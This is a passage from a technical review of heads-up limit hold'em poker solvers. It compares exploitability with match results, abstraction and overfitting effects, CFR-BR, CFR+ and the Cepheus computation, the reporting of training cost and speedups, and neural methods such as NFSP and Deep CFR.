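because no opponent can win more from an agent than a best response does. Rockhopper's winnings against Hyperborean could have been anywhere from −300 to +135 mbb/g, and a result of 3 is compatible with either agent being the less exploitable.

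Ordinary opponents leave most of that range unused because they don't look for an agent's weak spots. Suppose a flaw on the river loses an agent 2,000 mbb whenever it comes up. If normal play leads there once in 1,000 hands, the agent loses 2 mbb/g to the flaw in a match. A best response might be able to steer play there once in 20 hands, and the agent would then lose 100 mbb/g, less whatever the opponent gave up to get there. Cepheus plays the same way against everyone, so it doesn't steer play toward flaws and, like the equilibrium opponent of the timid player in Kuhn's game, gains nothing from many kinds of error.

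Abstraction is another reason the rankings differ. Agents that group cards in similar ways ignore similar distinctions between hands, so they are unlikely to exploit each other's resulting mistakes in a match. A best response doesn't group cards, so it can exploit all of these mistakes.

### When a better model of the game gives a worse strategy

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that solving a more detailed abstraction does not always give a less exploitable strategy. In its simplest example, the row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives the row player's winnings.

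| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability p, their expected payoffs against the four columns are 7, 2 + 8p, 8 − 3p and 6p. The highest payoff they can guarantee in the full game is 5.33, at p = 8/9, where the last two are equal.

Now suppose a solver works with an abstraction in which the column player has only a and b. Any p of at least 5/8 guarantees 7 in this abstraction, so the solver may return any of these strategies, including the true solution. In the full game they guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33. Adding column c makes the abstraction more accurate, and the solver's only answer is now p = 6/11, which guarantees 6.36 in the abstraction. In the full game it guarantees only 3.27, less than every answer from the cruder abstraction. Column c is strong against B, so adding it moves the row player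 toward A, but the abstraction still omits column d, which is strong against A.

The same thing happens in poker. Waugh and colleagues solved abstractions of Leduc hold'em and calculated how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the real game. Their figures are in thousandths of the first-round bet.

| What the player can distinguish | What the opponent can distinguish in the solver's model | Exploitability |
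|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 0 |
| King or not | King or not | 272 |
| Jack, queen or king | Jack, queen or king | 360 |
| Everything | Jack, queen or king | 491 |
| Nothing about the private card until the public card appears | Everything | 219 |

In the abstracted views, a player learns only whether the public card pairs the private one. Letting both players tell a jack from a queen made the strategy worse. In the most extreme case, a strategy that ignored its own card in the first round was less than half as exploitable as one that used all the cards but was trained against an opponent with a limited view. The second strategy exploited limits that a real opponent doesn't have.

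Waugh and colleagues also proved that if the opponent in the model plays the unabstracted game, giving the player a finer abstraction can never make the player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable.

These pathologies seem to be uncommon in HULHE when researchers enlarge an abstraction without changing its design. Johanson and colleagues divided hands into 5 groups per round, then split each group in two. They did the same starting from 6 groups. Exploitability fell slightly each time. They found the same steady decline with four abstraction methods. Exploitability can still rise when researchers change the method as well as the size.

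### Training longer can make things worse

Even with a fixed abstraction, the strategy that is best in the abstract game isn't the least exploitable one in the real game. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) measured how much CFR overfits in two abstractions of HULHE, each with 57 million information sets. In the first, which divided hands into 10 groups per round, exploitability fell to 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes on 48 cores, then rose to 305. In the second, with 9,000 groups, it fell to 241 within an hour, then rose to 289.

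The solver learns to beat an opponent who shares its abstraction, and after a while it improves only by exploiting that opponent's limits. Stopping early would help, but choosing when to stop requires repeatedly calculating exact exploitability in the full game, which takes too much computation for most researchers to do during training. The solver's convergence curve doesn't show when to stop, because exploitability in the abstract game keeps falling.

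### CFR-BR: training against the worst case

CFR-BR addresses the problem by removing the abstraction from the opponent, building on the safe case that Waugh and colleagues identified. One player uses an abstraction and learns with ordinary CFR, while the other sees every card and plays a best response to the first player's current strategy. The first player converges to the least exploitable strategy that its abstraction can express. This convergence is guaranteed only if the abstraction lets the player remember all earlier observations, though the algorithm has also worked well without that.

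The exact method would need a full best-response calculation on every pass, so the practical version uses sampling. On each pass, the program deals a random flop and turn card, computes the opponent's best response for the remaining turn and river betting, updates the abstracted player's regrets against it, and discards the response. In the first two rounds, the opponent plays a strategy computed by ordinary CFR without abstraction. This opponent needs about 1 GB of memory with 48 cores running, while an unabstracted CFR opponent for the whole game would need 140 TB.

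Exploitability fell sharply. The table also gives the strategies' results against Hyperborean 2011, which uses an abstraction 100 times larger. The match results are accurate to ±1.2 mbb/g.

| Abstraction | Algorithm | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Against Hyperborean 2011 (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups per round | CFR | 305 | −27.9 |
| 10 groups per round | CFR-BR | 93 | −39.9 |
| 9,000 groups per round | CFR | 289 | −7.5 |
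| 9,000 groups per round | CFR-BR | 61 | −18.2 |

Within each abstraction, the CFR-BR strategy was three to five times less exploitable than the CFR strategy, but its match result was 11 or 12 mbb/g worse. It also lost to the CFR strategy directly, by between 17 and 26 mbb/g. An equilibrium of the abstract game can't lose to any strategy expressible in that game, including the CFR-BR strategy. The CFR-BR strategy constantly gives up small amounts to protect itself against an opponent who uses every card, but competition agents never exploit the CFR strategy's lack of that protection.

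Johanson and colleagues also made a strategy small enough to fit on a 1.44 MB floppy disk. It puts hands into two groups per round and has 96,056 information sets. CFR-BR brought its exploitability to 218 mbb/g, lower than that of five of the seven agents in the 2010 table, including Rockhopper. It would probably lose to most of them in a match, given the match results of the larger CFR-BR strategies.

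The abstraction also limits how low exploitability can go. CFR-BR reached 37 mbb/g with Hyperborean 2011's abstraction, which has 5.8 billion information sets. The group then tried an abstraction that lost no information until the river and used about 2 TB of memory. It reached 26.6 mbb/g, and Johanson estimates that more computing might have lowered this to 25. The result persuaded the group that their abstraction methods would not reach the 1 mbb/g target at a size they could run.

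### Twelve abstractions and three rankings

CFR-BR also let researchers judge an abstraction separately from the particular strategy that a solver finds in it. In *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013) built twelve abstractions with about 57 million information sets each. They played the abstractions' CFR strategies against each other for 10 million duplicate hands per pair, calculated those strategies' exploitability, and ran CFR-BR in each abstraction to find the least exploitable strategy it could represent.

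The abstractions differed in how they grouped hands:

- *Strength* uses the average chance of beating a random hand by the end, with extra weight for hands that can improve.
- *Spread* compares the whole range of strengths a hand might end up with. A pair of fours and a suited jack-ten have almost the same average, 0.570 and 0.575, but the jack-ten usually ends up either strong or weak.
- *Matchups* compares the chance of winning against each of eight groups of opposing hands.

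The abstractions also differed in whether they kept track of the group a hand belonged to in every earlier round. Using only the current group saves memory, which allows many more groups on the flop and turn.

| Earlier groups | First three rounds | River | Average match result | Exploitability, CFR | Exploitability, CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets | Spread | Matchups | 21.2 | 282 | 65 |
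| Forgets | Matchups | Matchups | 17.8 | 292 | 73 |
| Forgets | Spread | Strength | 15.1 | 340 | 81 |
| Forgets | Matchups | Strength | 11.9 | 356 | 89 |
| Forgets | Strength | Matchups | 7.3 | 318 | 85 |
| Forgets | Strength | Strength | 1.4 | 358 | 95 |
| Remembers | Spread | Matchups | −5.3 | 283 | 84 |
| Remembers | Spread | Strength | −6.4 | 282 | 91 |
| Remembers | Strength | Matchups | −7.7 | 289 | 90 |
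| Remembers | Strength | Strength | −8.1 | 289 | 90 |
| Remembers | Matchups | Matchups | −23.3 | 330 | 106 |
| Remembers | Matchups | Strength | −23.9 | 336 | 105 |

The rank correlation between match results and the exploitability of the strategies that played those matches is −0.01, so exploitability would not have helped predict the winner. The correlation between match results and the CFR-BR figures is 0.85, and the same three abstractions rank highest on both.

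The comparison had a flaw. The strength measure can take only 1,950 different values on the river, so the three forgetful abstractions that used it there left most of their 9,000 river groups empty. Johanson later added six forgetful abstractions that moved the spare river groups to earlier rounds. Over all 18 abstractions, the correlation is still much lower for ordinary exploitability (0.33) than for CFR-BR (0.93).

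The CFR-BR figure predicts match results better because it measures how much of the real game an abstraction preserves, which also helps in matches. The exploitability of a CFR strategy also depends on how much that strategy happens to overfit the abstraction. But the CFR-BR strategy did not play in these matches, so a developer who reports an abstraction's CFR-BR score and enters its CFR strategy in a competition is reporting the score of a different agent from the one competing.

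### Building agents to win

Some of the gap comes from deliberate design. *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Bard and Bowling, 2009) introduced grafting, the technique behind Hyperborean 2009. The developer first solves a coarse abstraction of the whole game to get a base strategy. The developer then divides the game into fragments and solves each one again with finer card groups, while the player follows the base strategy outside that fragment. Finally, the developer combines the refined pieces into one strategy. Because each fragment is solved separately, no single computation has to hold the whole detailed game.

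The grafted pieces distinguish hands much better than a single solution of the same computational size, which helps against normal opponents. But the solver computes each piece alongside the base strategy, while the finished agent combines it with other refined pieces. Bowling and colleagues call the technique unsound because nothing ensures that this combination is safe. They attribute both the better result against Cepheus and the rise in exploitability from 267 to 441 mbb/g to grafting.

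Tilting changes the payoffs instead. To make Polaris more aggressive for its 2008 match against professionals, the Alberta group ran CFR on games that slightly increased winnings or reduced losses. The strategy named Orange got 7% more whenever it won a pot. The group intended to trade some safety for better results against fallible humans, but Johanson and colleagues found that the tilted strategies were slightly *less* exploitable in the real game. Orange was exploitable for 227 mbb/g, compared with 235 for the untilted strategy from the same abstraction. In another abstraction, exploitability fell from 267 mbb/g with no winner's bonus to 261 with bonuses of 4% and 7%. Johanson and colleagues suggest that tilting masks some of the errors caused by abstraction. The reductions are only about 2% to 3%, so they are mainly evidence that an equilibrium of the abstract game isn't necessarily the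 least exploitable strategy in the real game.

PULPO took a third route, a *pure* strategy, which always takes the same action at a given information set instead of mixing. An opponent who knows the strategy can infer its cards much more easily, but one who doesn't may never notice. Giving up mixing may also do less harm than it seems when the probabilities come from an abstraction, because some of them are artefacts of that abstraction. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, by Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, turned this into a general method for adjusting abstract strategies for play in the full game. Purification keeps only the most likely action, and thresholding removes actions with small probabilities.

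### Results that go in circles

Matches can fail to produce a ranking. Agent A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a weaker form of this, A beats B, but B wins more from C than A does. In the 2010 table, for example, Rockhopper beat PULPO, but PULPO won 125 mbb/g from Littlerock and Rockhopper won only 77.

Full cycles are possible in poker, but exploitability limits the winning margins within them. Every agent in a cycle loses to another member, so its exploitability must be at least as large as that loss. If three agents are each exploitable for less than 5 mbb/g, they can't beat one another by more than 5 mbb/g, while agents exploitable for 300 mbb/g could form cycles with much larger margins.

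In practice, cycles seem rare among agents that come from the same process. The twelve CFR strategies in the 2013 comparison played 66 matches between them, and each beat every strategy below it in the table. Only two of those results were within the ±1.1 margin. This is weak evidence about competitions, because their agents come from many different developers.

Exploitability always gives a consistent order because it assigns each agent a single number, but that order doesn't necessarily predict who beats whom.

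### Is the worst case the right target?

Waugh and colleagues call exploitability the natural metric for any technique that, like a solver, tries to compute a strong strategy without knowing how the opponent will play. Measuring it doesn't require choosing opponents, whereas PULPO's title depended on Littlerock being in the field. Exploitability also improves only when the strategy gets closer to equilibrium, so researchers can use it as a stable target over many years.

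Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014) argue in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* that agents don't usually face a worst-case opponent who knows their whole strategy, so match results may matter more than exploitability in practice. They studied what happens when a solver gives the two players different abstractions. According to Johanson, the player with the finer abstraction tends to win more in matches but be more exploitable, while the player with the coarser one tends to win less and be less exploitable. CFR-BR is the extreme case, in which the opponent has no abstraction.

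To win more from particular opponents, a developer can build a counter-strategy. Bard and colleagues describe restricted Nash response, in which the solver forces the opponent to follow a model of the real opponent's play with probability p and lets it play freely otherwise. With p = 0 the result is an equilibrium, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Values in between produce strategies that exploit the model as much as possible for a given level of risk.

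A related method, data biased response, builds its opponent model from observed hands and relies on it more where there are more observations. The Alberta group used a million hands that humans had played against Polaris on a play-money site. Johanson reports that the resulting strategy won 341 ± 59 mbb/g from the site's players, while Polaris 2008 won 120 ± 14 and two of the 2007 strategies won 145 and 155. The counter-strategy did this with a much coarser abstraction than Polaris 2008. The difference is large, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, since different people may have played each program.

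The experiment supports both sides. Ordinary strategies win much less than they could against weak players, so exploitability is a poor guide to winnings in such a field. The experiment also shows that an opponent can learn enough from observed hands to profit, without a copy of anyone's strategy. An agent that plays millions of hands without changing its strategy gives its opponents the same opportunity. Some strategies are also public, and visitors to the Cepheus website could inspect its probabilities, so a fully informed opponent is realistic.

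Exploitability should carry the most weight when comparing solvers, because a solver's output has to work against opponents that aren't known in advance. The objection that exploitability is unrealistic is strongest when it is used to predict losses. Cepheus won only 4% to 25% of the Alberta agents' exploitability when it played them, and this share varied most between agents built by different methods. A match against a near-equilibrium opponent is an easy way to check whether an improvement in exploitability has made ordinary play worse, as happened with CFR-BR in the smaller abstractions.

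Some mistakes also add nothing to exploitability. Johanson points out that an equilibrium strategy may fold the best possible hand, but only after an action that no sensible opponent would take. A best response avoids that action because it loses money, so it never takes advantage of the error. His group saw a practical case in no-limit hold'em, where their strategies called with too many weak hands when an opponent made the poor play of betting everything as the first action of the hand. A weaker player could use that bet to turn the game into something close to a coin flip. Two strategies with zero exploitability can therefore earn quite different amounts from the same bad player, and only matches will show which one earns more.

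## Counting the cost of training

Exploitability and match results describe a finished strategy but not the time or hardware used to produce it. Researchers report these training resources in at least eight units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | Rounds of updates to the strategy | How much of the game each round covers |
| Nodes touched | Positions visited during training | The time spent on each, and what counts as a position |
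| Sampled episodes | Hands of self-play | How many alternative actions the solver tries in each hand |
| Gradient steps | Updates to a neural network | The size of the network and of each batch of data, and the cost of producing the data |
| Core-hours | Processor cores × hours | The speed of the cores |
| GPU-hours | GPUs × hours | The GPU model, and how busy the program keeps it |
| Wall-clock time | Hours from start to finish | The number of machines |
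| Memory | Bytes stored | Whether the data sits in fast memory or on a slow disk |

Iteration counts cause the most confusion because the work in an iteration depends on the variant of CFR. An iteration of *chance-sampled* CFR deals one set of private and public cards and works through all the betting with them. HULHE has 8 + 70 + 630 + 5,670 = 6,378 betting sequences that end in a decision, so each iteration updates that many information sets. *Public chance sampling* deals only the public cards and covers every private hand. A full pass covers every possible deal.

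| Type of iteration | Cards it deals at random | Information sets it updates in HULHE |
|---|---|---|
| Chance sampling | Private and public | 6,378 |
| Public chance sampling | Public only | 6.9 million |
| Full pass, suits merged | None | 1.38 × 10¹³ |

A million chance-sampled iterations make about 1/2,000 as many updates as one full pass. Papers can also differ on whether an iteration updates one player or both. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm's *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* counts updating both players as one iteration. Counting each player's update separately would double the number of iterations reported.

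Training cost measured in nodes touched depends on what the researcher counts as a node. One iteration of public chance sampling counts as 6,378 nodes if they are public positions, 6.9 million if they are information sets, or 6.9 billion if they are game states, so a paper that uses this unit needs to state which it means.

Time is easier to define, though it depends on the hardware and the code. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a no-limit solver that runs about 3.3 times as fast on five processor threads as on one, which cuts wall-clock time by 70% but raises core-hours by about half. Reporting both iterations and time helps separate a better algorithm from faster code. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 15 games. The paper's simpler method beat one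 rival, which makes an extra calculation on every iteration, on most games by both measures.

### What CFR+ changes

Cepheus's algorithm, CFR+, makes four changes to CFR, which Tammelin and colleagues list:

- It resets negative regrets to zero after every pass, as the first section described.
- It updates the players in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy.
- It covers every card on every pass, whereas many CFR programs sample.
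- It gives pass number t a weight of t in the average strategy. In a run of 100 passes, the first ten then make up 1% of the average instead of 10%.

The reset lets CFR+ return at once to an action that starts doing better. Tammelin and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem about *tracking regret*, which compares the algorithm with a plan that may switch actions up to k − 1 times. After T passes, the tracking regret of CFR+'s update rule is at most

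k × L × √(number of actions × T),

where L is the largest possible difference between the values of two actions. The corresponding regret for CFR's rule can grow in proportion to T after a single switch.

The standard guarantee on how fast CFR+ approaches equilibrium is no better than CFR's, so the evidence that CFR+ is faster comes from experiments. Tammelin and colleagues ran both algorithms on a small coin-matching game and on random games in which each player has 1,000 actions.

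| Game | Target exploitability | CFR passes | CFR+ passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin matching | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random, 1,000 actions each | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| Random, 1,000 actions each | 0.0001 | More than 10,000 | 331 |

In the random games, CFR+ needs about a sixth as many passes to reach the looser target and less than a thirtieth as many to reach the tighter one. Any single figure for its speedup would therefore depend on the target at which the researchers stopped.

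Nguyen and colleagues note that many papers test algorithms that update the players in turn but prove results only for simultaneous updates. They found a game in which their own algorithm converges to an equilibrium only when the players update in turn.

### The Cepheus computation

Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on 200 machines, each with 24 cores running at 2.1 GHz, 32 GB of memory and a 1 TB disk. One machine handled the start of the game and the other 199 shared the subgames. The computation took 68.5 days, of which 66.9 went to the 1,579 passes, at an average of 61 minutes each. On 4,800 cores, 68.5 days is 900 core-years.

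The cluster updated about 3.8 billion information sets a second, or nearly 800,000 per core. Keeping the data on disk slowed the cluster by only about 5%, because each machine fetched the next subgames while it worked on the current ones.

The 900 core-years include computing an average strategy that the group later discarded. The program computed this average as it went because CFR's guarantee applies to the average of the strategies from all the passes. When the group measured both, the average was more exploitable than the strategy from the last pass. No theorem guaranteed that the last strategy would be good, so the group could rely on it only because they could calculate its exploitability exactly, which isn't possible in most games of this size.

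### Why the storage figures differ

Published estimates of the memory needed to solve heads-up limit hold'em range from more than ten petabytes to 10.9 tebibytes (TiB, 2⁴⁰ bytes each). The estimates differ because they are based on storing different data.

| Published figure | What it stores | Bytes per action |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 petabytes | Probably regrets and average strategy, suits not merged | 16 |
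| 523 terabytes | Regrets and average strategy, suits merged | 16 |
| 262 TiB | The same, in less precise numbers | 8 |
| 10.9 TiB | Compressed regrets only | About a third of a byte |

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) gives the largest memory figure, 13 petabytes. It doesn't show the calculation, but 16 bytes for each action in the unmerged game comes to that total. Johanson's figure for the merged game, which has 3.589 × 10¹³ actions, is 523 terabytes. This appears to be in binary units too, since 16 bytes per action comes to 574 terabytes in decimal units. Halving the precision reduces it to 262 TiB.

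Compression accounts for only part of the drop from 262 TiB to 10.9 TiB. The smaller figure excludes the average strategy, and omitting it halves the storage to 131 TiB. Compressing the regrets by a factor of 12 accounts for the rest. Bowling and colleagues report compression ratios of about 13 before file-system overhead. The cluster had 6.4 TB of memory in total, so even the compressed regrets had to be stored on disk.

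To compress the regrets, the program multiplies each by a scaling factor and drops the fractional part. It also orders the cards so that similar hands are next to each other, predicts each value from earlier ones and stores only the prediction errors, which are small. A larger scaling factor keeps more precision but takes more space.

Tammelin and colleagues tested 11 scaling factors on Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game with one private card. For the first 100 passes, all 11 gave the same results. After that, the runs with small factors fell behind, and four of them failed to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 passes. Small factors don't always save memory either, because a run that converges more slowly needs more passes and builds up larger regrets, which take more space.

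### Reading the curve

A test that stopped at pass 100 would have found no difference between those 11 settings, which is a good reason to publish a whole curve. Bowling and colleagues plot Cepheus's exploitability against CPU-years, with both scales logarithmic. A straight line on this plot means that each doubling of computation divides exploitability by the same factor, which can be calculated from the slope.

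Training started from random play, which is exploitable for about 3,466 mbb/g, and ended with a strategy exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g. Exploitability fell by a factor of about 3,500 over 1,579 passes, a rough average rate slightly faster than one over the number of passes. CFR is only guaranteed to reduce exploitability like one over the square root of the number of passes. At that rate, the same improvement would have taken 12 million passes, or about 1,400 years on the same cluster.

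If the curve were straight, reaching 10 mbb/g would have taken about 110 core-years, and the last halving, from 2 mbb/g to 1, would have taken more than 400, nearly half the total. These are estimates from two points, and the real curve can bend, but they show how much the computation required depends on the target exploitability. A solver that reaches 10 mbb/g in 200 core-years would look more efficient than Cepheus if a paper compared only total core-years, but it would be less efficient at that target.

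Some newer algorithms make curves harder to read. Zhang and colleagues improve on earlier versions of CFR by heavily discounting early passes and gradually relaxing the discount. The weight at each pass depends on the planned length of the run. The result at pass 200 of a 1,000-pass run therefore differs from the result of a run planned for 200 passes, so a fair comparison needs a separate run for each length.

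Across ten games, Zhang and colleagues' best method ended with exploitability 12.5 orders of magnitude lower, on average, than the best earlier method. Averages like this depend heavily on small games, where exploitability can fall almost to zero. For HULHE, the time needed to reach a useful target, such as 1 mbb/g, is a better measure. Zhang and colleagues recommend a different version of their method for large poker games, because the version that produced this average does less well in most poker-like games.

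### What sampling and abstraction cost

Before CFR+, programs for HULHE relied on sampling and abstraction to reduce the computation needed for training. In chance sampling, the solver deals one hand to each player on each iteration, so its estimate of an action's value depends on the single hand the opponent was dealt. Each iteration is fast, but its estimates are noisy.

Johanson and colleagues tried three ways of sampling less. One goes through all of the updating player's hands against one opposing hand, which updates more information sets. Another goes through all the opposing hands against one of the player's, which makes the update more accurate. Public chance sampling does both. On each sampled river it compares 1,081 hands with the 990 that the opponent could hold against each, about a million pairs. The sorting method from the exact exploitability calculation lets it do this in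 roughly the time needed to go through a list of 1,081 hands.

Public chance sampling converged faster than chance sampling in both poker and Bluff, a dice game with hidden rolls. The poker tests included several abstractions of HULHE and two shortened games that needed no abstraction, with 16 million and 94 million information sets. Each iteration of public chance sampling does much more work, so comparing the methods by iterations would have exaggerated the gain. Bowling and colleagues later found that CFR+, which doesn't use sampling, needs considerably less computation than the best sampled versions of CFR.

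Abstraction-based agents still took far less computation to train than Cepheus. The better of the two CFR runs in the previous section's overfitting experiments reached an exploitability of 241 mbb/g in at most 48 core-hours, while Cepheus took 7.9 million core-hours. Cepheus is about 240 times less exploitable and took at least 160,000 times as much computation. Many users would choose the abstraction-based strategy, but because of the overfitting, more computation wouldn't have improved it.

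### Speed claims and their baselines

Papers on faster solvers usually report speedups over an existing program, so the figures depend on which program is used for comparison. *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim, 2024) reports speeds up to 401 times those of the Python version of CFR in OpenSpiel, the games library from the first section, and up to 204 times those of its C++ version. The introduction to *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* gives maximum speedups of 18,889 and 3,413 over the same two versions, while its results section gives about 27,000 and 4,100. The table shows the average time per iteration, in milliseconds, for five of that paper's seven games.

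| Game | Positions | New solver, GPU | New solver, not parallelized | OpenSpiel, C++ | OpenSpiel, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 14.3 | 0.79 | 0.039 | 1.04 |
| Leduc hold'em | 9,400 | 25.2 | 51.3 | 13.4 | 154 |
| Liar's Dice | 290,000 | 38.6 | 1,310 | 60.8 | 1,530 |
| Small Battleship | 2.3 million | 25.7 | 13,100 | 5,380 | 32,100 |
| Large Battleship | 52 million | 22.0 | 19,600 | 89,600 | 590,000 |

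The GPU's time per iteration hardly changes as the games grow by a factor of almost a million. Most of that time is probably the fixed overhead of starting work on the GPU, so the speedup grows mainly because the other programs take longer on larger games. In Kuhn poker, the GPU program is about 360 times slower than the C++ one.

The fourth column separates the effect of the GPU from the rest of the design. In Large Battleship, the GPU version is about 890 times faster than the same solver without parallelization, which is 4.6 times faster than OpenSpiel's C++ code. The new solver uses a different formulation of CFR that can do less work per iteration. The 890-fold speedup is therefore a better estimate of the GPU's contribution than the 4,100-fold speedup over OpenSpiel.

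OpenSpiel covers many kinds of games and isn't a specialised poker solver. Li and Huang state that the GPU program is much slower than the best single-threaded poker code, though their experiments don't include that code. They compare their own solver with PokerRL, an open-source program designed for poker, and report that theirs reached about seven times lower exploitability in the same time. They turned off the features that PokerRL lacks, such as pruning, so that both programs solved the same game.

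How much longer PokerRL would need to reach seven times lower exploitability depends on how quickly its exploitability falls. It would need 7 times as long if exploitability falls like one over the running time, 49 times as long if it falls like one over the square root, and only 2.6 times as long if it falls like one over the square. The test also covered just one no-limit river position, with a game tree of 93 nodes. Li and Huang's GPU-CFR was 30 to 80 times faster than another GPU solver, a speedup much smaller than 4,100 but probably more useful to someone choosing a solver.

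### Solving the game again

Nobody seems to have published a new solution of the full game since 2020, though hardware and algorithms have improved. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* suggests its method could work inside an architecture like Cepheus's, but its largest test game is far smaller than the full game.

By a rough calculation, one modern machine might be enough. Each pass has to read and write 10.9 TiB of compressed regrets, about 24 TB in total. At an assumed 10 GB per second, which a few fast solid-state drives can reach, this would take 40 minutes per pass, or about six weeks for 1,579 passes. In 61 minutes, the original time per pass, a GPU capable of 20 trillion operations a second could perform about 5,000 on each information set, which looks like plenty. Compression may be the bottleneck, since the program would have to unpack and repack about 144 TB of regrets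 on every pass.

A newer algorithm might need fewer passes but could need more storage. The method of Zhang and colleagues works mainly by changing the weights in the average strategy, so the solver has to store that average. Cepheus halved its storage by not keeping the average.

### Costs that papers often leave out

Reports usually count the computation for a single successful run and leave out the computation spent choosing settings. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method that adjusted CFR's settings during a run using a separate program, which took 24 hours to train on 200 cores. Those 4,800 core-hours, about the same as one Cepheus pass, would add little to a full solution of HULHE but would far exceed the computation for Leduc hold'em, where OpenSpiel's C++ code runs 1,000 iterations in 13 seconds. Tuning is easier to justify if the settings carry over to many games. Zhang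 and colleagues derived their own schedules from three small games and used them unchanged on 17.

Abstractions also take work to build and test. A designer must group up to 2.4 billion combinations of private and public cards for the river alone, then test how good the groups are. The previous section's comparison of twelve abstractions required 24 exploitability calculations, one for each of two strategies per abstraction. At 76 CPU-days each, these total five CPU-years, far more than the few dozen core-hours that ordinary CFR needs to reach its best result in an abstraction of that size.

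Computing twenty exact points on an exploitability curve takes about four CPU-years. That is under 1% of the CPU time used to train Cepheus but hundreds of times what it takes to train a small abstraction-based agent. If researchers use those points to decide when to stop training, the CPU time spent computing them counts as training time.

Some agents do much of their computation during play. Li and Huang's solver takes 47 to 54 milliseconds per iteration after the flop, so it can complete about 100 iterations in a five-second decision. Those times exclude the training of the neural network that estimates the value of positions beyond the solver's horizon. Neural solvers such as Deep CFR do most of their computation before play and then need only a quick network evaluation for each decision.

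Searching during play takes little computation if the agent plays few hands. Five threads working for five seconds use 25 core-seconds per decision, not counting the GPU. At that rate, 900 core-years would be enough for about 1.1 billion decisions. With three decisions per hand, that is almost 400 million hands, or six times as many as the imaginary player in the definition of "essentially solved" would play in a lifetime. The comparison ignores differences in hardware and in how well the agents play. For an agent that will play only a few thousand hands, the computation per decision matters much more than the computation needed to solve the whole game in advance.

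## How neural solvers have been compared

Exact exploitability takes minutes to compute for a neural solver in flop hold'em (FHP) but GPU-days in HULHE, so the published evidence is mostly exploitability figures for small games and match results for HULHE.

### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which learns poker from the raw cards and bets. It builds on fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

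Each NFSP agent has two networks. One learns by trial and error how much each action wins, which gives an approximate best response. The other learns to imitate the agent's past best-response play, which gives an approximate average strategy. At the start of each hand, the agent chooses the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise. The average network learns only from hands played with the best-response network.

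For HULHE, the input is a list of 288 numbers that records the cards dealt in each round and the calls and raises each player has made. It includes no labels for which hands are strong or which are alike. Each of the two networks has about 1.9 million weights.

In Leduc hold'em, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 chips, about 6% of an ante. DQN, a standard deep learning method for single-player problems, stayed highly exploitable even with the best of the 12 settings Heinrich and Silver tried. In heads-up limit hold'em, they measured only match results, against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

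| Opponent | NFSP's winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

The margins are probably standard errors. During training, Heinrich and Silver tested the agent over 25,000 hands at a time and reported a standard error below 10 mbb/g. With 25,000 independent hands, the standard error would be about 32 mbb/g, but with 25,000 deals played in duplicate it would be 8 to 10, judging by Cepheus's matches. If the final matches were the same length, the 95% intervals are about ±17 mbb/g, and only the loss to escabeche is clearly different from zero.

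Heinrich and Silver describe NFSP as competitive with superhuman programs because the top half of the 2014 field won up to 50 mbb/g from one another. That description is generous, since a loss of 52 mbb/g is about what professionals aim to win from weaker players. Still, the matches show that a network with no built-in poker knowledge could come within a few dozen mbb/g of programs built on years of abstraction work.

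The agent in the table also differs slightly from the one the theory describes, because Heinrich and Silver entered a "greedy" version that always takes the average network's most likely action. Late in training, the average strategy lost about 50 mbb/g against SmooCT and the greedy version lost about 20. Like PULPO's pure strategy, the greedy version may do better against opponents that don't look for weaknesses and worse against a best response. The convergence result in Leduc is for the average strategy, so it doesn't show how exploitable the greedy version is.

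### How Deep CFR works

Deep CFR, by Brown and colleagues, keeps CFR's update rule but replaces the table of regrets with a network. A run goes as follows.

1. Each player gets an *advantage network*, which predicts how much better each action is than the player's current strategy. At first it predicts zero for everything.
2. The program plays through 10,000 partial hands for one player. It tries every action at that player's decisions, but samples a single action for the opponent and a single outcome for each deal.
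3. At every decision, it turns the network's predictions into probabilities in proportion to the positive ones, as CFR does with regrets. If no prediction is positive, it takes the action with the highest one.
4. It works back from the end of the hand, calculates each action's advantage and stores the results in a memory with the iteration number. It also records the opponent's action probabilities in a separate memory.
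5. It trains a new advantage network from random weights on everything in that player's memory, with results from iteration t weighted by t.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for the other player, which completes one iteration.
7. After the last iteration, it trains one more network on the recorded action probabilities. This network plays the average strategy.

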